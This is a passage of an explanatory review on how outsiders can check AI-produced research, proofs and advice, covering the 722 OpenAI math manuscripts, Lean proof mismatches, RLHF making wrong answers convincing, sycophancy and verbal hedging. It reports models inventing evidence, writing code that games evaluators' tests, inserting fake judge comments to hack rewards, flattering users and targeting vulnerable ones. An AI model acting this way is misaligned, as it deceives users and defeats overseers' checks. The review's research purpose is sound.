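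One reason is that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. The later reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Some of the AI's proposals also included more work than anyone could do in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's output, and a reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped the human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas and no human ones, but excluding those six did not change the result.

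The specialists were well calibrated about human ideas, in that their average forecast of effectiveness was almost exactly right. But they were poor at discriminating between good and bad ideas. The scores that individual ideas received before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI's ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

Finding out which ideas worked cost an average of about $2,660 per project in pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus. That excludes computing costs and the $50 for each review. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, so specialists may be better at judging proposals in fields where results are more predictable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, and a newer one might propose better ideas, or bad ideas that are harder to recognise.

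### AI research graded by people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested finished papers instead of proposals. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8 running as an agent, a system that works through a long task on its own. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to further computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

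The paper that scored 1 was about how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old, for models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A careful general reader might also have noticed that a few failures don't rule out every other signal. But Nguyen also knew that the work largely repeated two earlier papers, which that reader would not have known. He had spent months on the same question, so he was much better placed to judge whether the agent had tried the promising options.

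The other paper studied the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, who reviewed it, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main traits and that one of the measures might be circular. An outsider could still have thought the paper was careful. Both agents had dropped their more ambitious claims after small tests and reported negative results with many caveats, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented data.

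In this case, the writing did not make the papers look better than they were. Both reviewers complained about dense prose, and both papers exceeded the page limit. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text and 16 references, while the original had 15 figures and 52 references. An outsider could have correctly rejected it on these grounds. However, a later model could fix the prose, figures and references without improving the experiments.

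AI reviewing tools raised many of the same objections as the specialists, but listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones. One tool recommended accepting early drafts. An outsider using these tools would have learned much of what was wrong with the papers, but not which problems mattered most. Because both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the tools would have recognised a good one.

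The specialists may have been harsher because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Two papers are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures.

### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematical results can be hard to check even though they don't depend on experiments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

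On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* credits OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*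 (2026) credits experts. Mint also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

Together that makes 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. The real share with errors may be much higher, because some of the other 705 may not have been read closely yet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

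Even specialists find some of the manuscripts hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Because there are hundreds of manuscripts, mathematicians also have to use surface cues to decide which are worth reading.

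News coverage could easily have misled an outsider about who had checked the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

OpenAI arranged some of the checking in advance for three further results, which it announced on 26 October. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how quickly computers can solve certain puzzles. According to Inc. Russia, the specialists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will check it. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. The three are among the people best qualified for the job, but few others have their expertise,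 and they can't check hundreds of results.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results in the October release come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The code states the theorem and every step of the proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before it. If the code passes with no gaps and no extra assumptions, the theorem it states is true. Anyone can rerun the check without understanding the mathematics. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to study the structure of the proofs.

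Lean checks only the theorem as the code states it. Suppose a manuscript claims something about all prime numbers, but the code mistakenly restricts the claim to even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a proof that all of them equal 7. A specialist therefore has to read the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, to confirm that it matches the manuscript's claim.

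The proof in the code may also differ from the one in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. The false proof relied on this equation:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At $x = 0$ the left side is 1 and the right side is $-1$, so the equation is wrong. The correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When the researchers asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors and the code passed. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was right.

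Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One of the paper's intermediate results and the closest match in the Lean code are:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Each line limits the size of the function $N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives up to order $m$, using the size of $F$ and its derivatives. $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of $F$, so the machine check doesn't cover the paper's claim at this point.

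Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says the code probably reflects a genuine solution that differs from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between code and paper matters mainly to mathematicians who want to use one of the paper's intermediate results. An outsider who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, as long as a specialist has confirmed the formal statement.

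Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. A specialist can still compare a particular proof with its code, and *Unit* (2026) proposes a way of writing formal proofs that makes this easier. But AI-written code can make the comparison tedious. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library, which people have built over years.

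Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally claimed that there had been no progress on the main result for its problems for at least a decade. Experts who went through the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Like Nguyen, they could see this because they knew the earlier papers.

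### Checking a claim without judging its prose

Outsiders can most easily check claims that come with something to run or calculate. The students could have put the circuit into a simulator, and anyone who can substitute zero for $x$ can reject the false factorisation. A Lean proof is nearly as easy for them to check if a named specialist with no stake in the result has confirmed that the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, matches the claim.

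An outsider judging an experimental research idea can ask whether anyone has carried it out, and whether the people who judged the results knew if a human or an AI proposed it. In Si and colleagues' study, the AI's ideas lost their lead over the human ones once reviewers could see the experimental results.

Knowing how many attempts failed also helps. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for peer review and report only the ones that reviewers accept. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but Sutherland wants it to also publish the ones its model could not solve. Publishing those would give outsiders a better idea of what the model can do, though it would not show whether a particular proof is right.

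Others also need to be able to repeat the work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. According to Engadget, OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Sutherland advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can rerun the model.

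Outsiders can't apply any of these checks to OpenAI's claimed result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

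## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Non-experts accept many wrong answers from chatbots, perhaps partly because of how companies train the chatbots. Much of that training rewards a model for answers people approve of. If people often approve of wrong answers that look right, the model may learn to write more of them. Few researchers deny that this can happen, but they disagree about how much it does, and the best-known experiment has serious faults.

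### How the training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has four steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to imitate examples of good answers.
2. People rate the model's answers, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings.
4. The first model answers many more questions and the reward model scores the answers. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

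In step 4, the reward model scores the answers because having people score every one would be too slow and expensive. A penalty keeps the first model from becoming too different from its original version.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. Measuring it may take several experts with no time limit.
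- The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the judgment of one person with limited time.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic substitute for that judgment, usually the reward model's score.

The model is trained only to score well with a reward model, which is itself trained to predict human ratings. The reward model therefore reproduces people's mistakes and adds some of its own. If the model exploits a mistake that only the reward model makes, people will notice the bad answers and reject them, but they will approve of bad answers that exploit a mistake they also make.

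### A small example

Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers about tenancy law are correct. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones come with a persuasive explanation, and the rest are plain. For an idealised version of step 4, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the probability of each answer $y$ after training as

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

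Here $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Suppose the raters know no law, so a persuasive answer gets a reward of 1 and a plain one gets 0. If $\beta$ is 2.2, then $e^{\beta}$ is about 9, so training multiplies the odds of a persuasive answer over a plain one by about 9. The share of persuasive answers rises from 50% to 90%. The share of correct answers doesn't change, because the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

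If the raters know some law and a correct answer earns an extra 0.5, correct answers become about three times as likely relative to wrong ones, so their share rises to 75%. The table assumes that readers accept 80% of persuasive wrong answers and 40% of plain wrong ones.

| | Before training | Raters know no law | Raters know some law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Persuasive answers | 50% | 90% | 90% |
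| Wrong answers that readers accept | 60% | 76% | 76% |
| Wrong and accepted, as a share of all answers | 30% | 38% | 19% |

In the last column, the model has become more accurate and its remaining mistakes have become more convincing. Readers accept fewer wrong answers overall because they see fewer, but they miss a larger share of the ones they see, which a study that measured only accuracy would not detect.

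### The experiment

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

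For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one that predicted people's ratings of arguments about such passages and one that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because the students mostly wrote simple tests of their own.

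| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness did not improve much. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on Arena votes.

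The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it got wrong. The error rates count both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. About half of the answers about passages were correct, so accepting all answers more readily would have left the error rate roughly unchanged. It rose instead, which means that evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in one setting they did worse than chance.

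Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and they used the full three minutes on the passages before and after the model's training. On programs written after training, they spent slightly longer and ran slightly more tests. In each setting, at least 71% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training than before it. Wen and colleagues had also dropped candidates who blindly agreed with the model in a practice round, so the remaining evaluators may have been more sceptical than ordinary users. But three minutes is too short to read a whole passage, and a user with more time could check more.

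### How the wrong answers changed

The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. Afterwards it was more convincing, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator who checked the passage would have found them.

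The arguments became more consistent too. In one case, the original model's argument started in favor of option A and ended in favor of option B, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's argument favored the same wrong option throughout.

Before the training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test, but after it, some passed all three to five tests that evaluators tried. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

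The evaluators were right to look for arguments that contradict themselves and programs that fail simple tests, because both are good evidence of a mistake. Training can remove these signs from a model's output without the model having anything like an intention to deceive. If training penalises only the mistakes that a quick check can find, most of the mistakes that remain will be ones that such a check misses.

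### The reward model never saw the passage

The main critique is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. It appeared online in December 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a year after Wen's paper. They had planned to build on Wen's experiment but found two problems in its code for the passage task.

First, the reward models scored each argument without the passage. Their only inputs were the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but had almost no way to check whether it was. The critics say the paper never mentions this. An appendix table does omit the passage from its list of the reward models' inputs, but the text does not explain the omission.

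Second, the model rarely saw enough of the passage during training to answer the question. The experiment used Llama 2, which can take in 4,096 tokens, but the code set a limit of 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The model could usually only guess. When the critics repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

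They then fixed both problems in the setting based on Arena votes. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. Their appendix gives the rise during training as 36% to 70%. Either way, the model became much more accurate, whereas Wen's model had stayed at about 50%.

The dispute is partly about the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues contrasted their study with earlier ones that deliberately set up a model to deceive. Chandna and colleagues argue that a study belongs with those earlier ones if its model can't find the answer and the judge scoring it can't check it.

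According to the critics, Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other information to check the arguments against.

The reply reasonably defends withholding the passage from the reward model, since someone with no legal training who rates an answer about eviction can't check it against the relevant law either. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't read the passage. A chatbot that has learned the right notice period can win approval by giving it, while Wen's model rarely had the information it needed to win approval with a correct answer.

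### What survives the critique

The critics reran one of the three settings and found that accuracy can rise a great deal under this kind of training. They did not repeat the human study, so their result doesn't show whether people could spot the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Those answers may have become more convincing, as in the last column of the small example.

Their explanation also goes further than their data. They attribute the original result entirely to the two problems with the passages. But when they put those problems back and kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the model was no longer exploiting the reward. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have mattered too. Their definition is narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. It would exclude a model that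 wins more approval while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, and the two tests ran the actual program, so the reward contained some information about correctness. The critics did not repeat the training for this task.

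The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the training, and on the passage task, models trained with a judge that did not have the passage learned to convince people who did. But the study can't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or one as large. Chandna and colleagues find the risk plausible but think the reported effects are probably much inflated, so 65% and 70% are not reliable estimates of how often people accept wrong answers from commercial chatbots.

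### A judge that could see the whole problem

A more recent experiment avoids the problem of missing information but uses an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, set the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. It saw the full problem and solution but not the official answer, and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

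Training on this judge's approval at first improved accuracy on new problems, which peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

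This supports the basic mechanism in a capable model and avoids the faults in Wen's experiment. It is weaker evidence about human readers, who would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of a solution. A developer with an answer key can stop training at the peak, before the decline, but most legal or medical advice has no answer key for locating that peak.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions and pick the better one, as many human raters do. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

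### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Some wrong answers are convincing because the reader already believes them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when that belief is false. For example, a tenant who writes "I think he has to give me 90 days" may lead the model to confirm this.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score replies higher when they agree with the user. They took factual questions, added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

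They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy became more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the raters reward.

The size of the effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. If that rate is $p$, the effect in their analysis is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. If the model already corrects the tenant about the notice period nearly every time, training does little to make it agree more often.

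The researchers also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop the training from increasing sycophancy. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. The researchers wrote the agreeing and correcting replies specifically for the study, and the public reward models they tested may differ from companies' own.

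### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

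Automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The user trials were a poor check on the new reward because they measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win clicks would do well in them.

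The case shows that user approval can mislead an experienced AI developer, but it is weaker evidence that wrong answers became more convincing. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of user approval alone is unclear. Its account gives no figures for accuracy or for how many wrong answers users accepted. The flattery was so obvious that the company recognised the problem within days, whereas an error such as a wrong notice period could go unnoticed for much longer.

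### Users' clicks and annotators' ratings

Evidence about users' clicks may not apply to ratings by paid annotators. Annotators rate answers to other people's questions, often with written instructions and time to look things up, while users rate answers to their own questions, usually before acting on the answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. They doubt only that Wen's experiment shows much about training on annotators' ratings.

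Users sometimes know more than annotators, as when a programmer has already run the code. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users may also believe the misconceptions in their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that training on ratings from the person who asked makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from someone else, though they have not tested this.

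Visitors to Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so their votes are closer to user feedback than to annotators' ratings. One of Wen's reward models was trained on those votes.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll (one of Wen's critics) and colleagues trained models to win positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. The models reliably learned to manipulate these users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behave normally with the rest. A company that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. However, real users may not respond the way simulated ones do.

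### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid training on human approval where a program can check the result, as with maths problems that have known answers. The training reward is then close to the true reward, and a wrong answer gets no reward, however convincing it is.

Wen and colleagues tried rewarding only correct options on the passage task and only programs that passed every test on the programming task. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. The reward on the passage task did nothing to improve the explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "not sure". On Kenton and colleagues' maths problems, peak accuracy was about 77% with training on the official answers and 73% with training on the judge's approval.

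An automatic check has to be thorough, though. Wen's original programming reward used only two simple tests, and after training, people accepted the model's wrong programs more often. If the check covers only the final answer, a model can also earn the full reward with a faulty explanation.

It's less clear how much training on checkable tasks helps in law or medicine. Some legal and medical questions have settled answers that a developer could use for training, and a model that reasons better may also make fewer legal mistakes. But no program can check whether a letter of advice covered everything that mattered to a particular tenant. According to OpenAI's account of its training in 2025, it combined several rewards, including whether answers were correct and whether users liked them. Adding checkable tasks gives correctness more weight in such a mixture, but people can still approve of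 a convincing mistake when nothing can check the answer. Neither Wen's nor Kenton's team measured whether training on checkable tasks changes a model's answers to questions that no program can check.

### Training for a weaker checker

Another approach is to reward answers that a less capable checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. They then rewarded correct solutions that a smaller model accepted, and trained the smaller model to reject wrong solutions written to fool it. People with limited time became better at judging the solutions written to be checked.

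A tidier layout alone does not produce this benefit. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to write its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the instruction and then fell quickly.

Their main remedy was debate, in which a second copy of the model criticised each solution and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, only two percentage points higher than without a critic, but it then held steady instead of falling. In a field with no answer key, that stability matters more than the two points because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

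The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. The limit kept the debate balanced but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, but the solver then began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

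A non-expert who read such a debate about her tenancy would have two persuasive texts to judge instead of one. The critic could help by pointing to something she can check, such as a condition the first answer overlooked. But Kenton and colleagues tested only maths, with an AI judge, and they expect persuasive arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjects without a clear right answer. Even in maths, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions.

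## Using the system's own expressions of uncertainty

The tenant can pay attention when a chatbot expresses doubt. If a reply begins "I'm not sure, but I think he has to give you 90 days", she may call an advocate before relying on it. Doubt that a system expresses in words is called verbal uncertainty, and a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "possibly" is a hedge.

Hedges are a useful check only if the system hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and readers treat hedged answers differently from the rest. Steyvers and colleagues' estimates for matched wording suggest that readers benefit when both conditions hold, but researchers have often studied the two separately.

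### How people respond to a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the responses of 404 readers in the United States. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. The questions were chosen so that most people would not know the answers and a search engine would not give them directly.

One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. By design, the AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was first-person in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Apart from the hedges, the answers were identical across the three groups.

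| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% | 64.7% |

The group without AI never saw its answers, so 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer on their own.

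First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI by six percentage points and raised their accuracy by nine, both statistically significant changes. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, participants accepted the AI's answer 67% of the time without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges, while their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. The difference between how often they accepted correct and incorrect answers rose from 21.5 points to 38. Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyze correct and incorrect answers separately, so this is weaker evidence than the overall results.

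Participants accepted about half of the wrong answers even when the AI hedged, and people without AI did slightly better overall. People without AI used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for the group that saw AI answers without hedges. That group was also faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per question rather than 2.1.

The AI was wrong half the time, which makes the comparison unfavorable to it. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate system, people using it without hedges would match the group without AI once it was right about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 58%. The experiment is therefore a poor reason to avoid AI altogether, but it shows that hedges can make a mediocre system less harmful.

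### Why impersonal hedges did less

Impersonal hedges changed agreement and accuracy in the same direction as first-person hedges, but the changes were smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two wordings was not significant either, so it is uncertain whether first-person hedges work better.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found first-person messages more engaging. Their participants' comments suggest another reason for the difference. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a difficult question. Readers may take "It's not clear" as a comment on the state of medical knowledge, which gives them less reason to doubt the AI.

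Impersonal hedges made people doubt the answers they were attached to. In the group that saw these hedges, agreement was 84.7% for answers without a hedge and 70.9% for answers with one. In the group that saw first-person hedges, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not statistically significant.

First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the first-person group were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two groups that used AI. General wariness helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but it would be less useful with one that is usually right.

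A few participants saw the hedges as a formality, thinking that the system was avoiding liability or that its developers had told it not to give medical advice. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure" as legal boilerplate has little reason to check the notice period.

### What random hedges can't show

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one. This let them measure how people react to a hedge separately from whether the system hedges in the right places. It also means the experiment can't show how much people would gain from well-placed hedges, or whether they would learn to rely on them.

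Random hedges raised accuracy only because the AI was wrong so often. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, accuracy was 15 points higher with a hedge than without one when the AI was wrong, and 12 points lower when it was right. With differences of that size, adding a hedge helps on average only if the answer is more than about 44% likely to be wrong. The differences were smaller in both directions for first-person hedges, and the same calculation gives a threshold of around 30%. Both thresholds ignore any effect on answers without hedges. Still, if a system were wrong 5% of the time, hedging at random would probably make its users slightly less accurate.

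The participants were also experienced crowd workers answering set questions in a single session. Someone worried about her own symptoms might take a hedge more seriously, or might want reassurance so much that she misses the hedge.

### How older models hedged

Models used to hedge very little. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, only about 5% of answers contained any phrase expressing confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for such phrases or for step-by-step reasoning, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and uncertainty in 14%.

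Confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and hedged answers 68% of the time. The hedges therefore carried some information, but a reader who trusted the confident answers would still often have been wrong. Training on human approval may partly explain this overconfidence, since annotators and a reward model both tended to rate hedged answers lower.

The shortage of hedges matters because readers seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with a confident phrase and on about the same share of those that began with a plain one, such as "The answer is". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

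People probably respond to hedges less outside the game, because the players had nothing else to judge by and lost no points for looking up an answer. But the result for plain statements is relevant to the tenant. The 90-day reply she received contained no hedge, so she may assume the chatbot is sure.

### Whether hedges reflect internal confidence

Researchers can compare a model's hedges with its accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues did, or with its internal confidence. Hedges are faithful when they match the model's internal confidence.

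Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithfulness by breaking an answer into separate claims and asking the model the same question 20 more times. The more of the new replies agree with a claim, the higher the model's confidence in it. Another language model rates how decisively the original answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer with $N$ claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\,\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\,\bigr|$$

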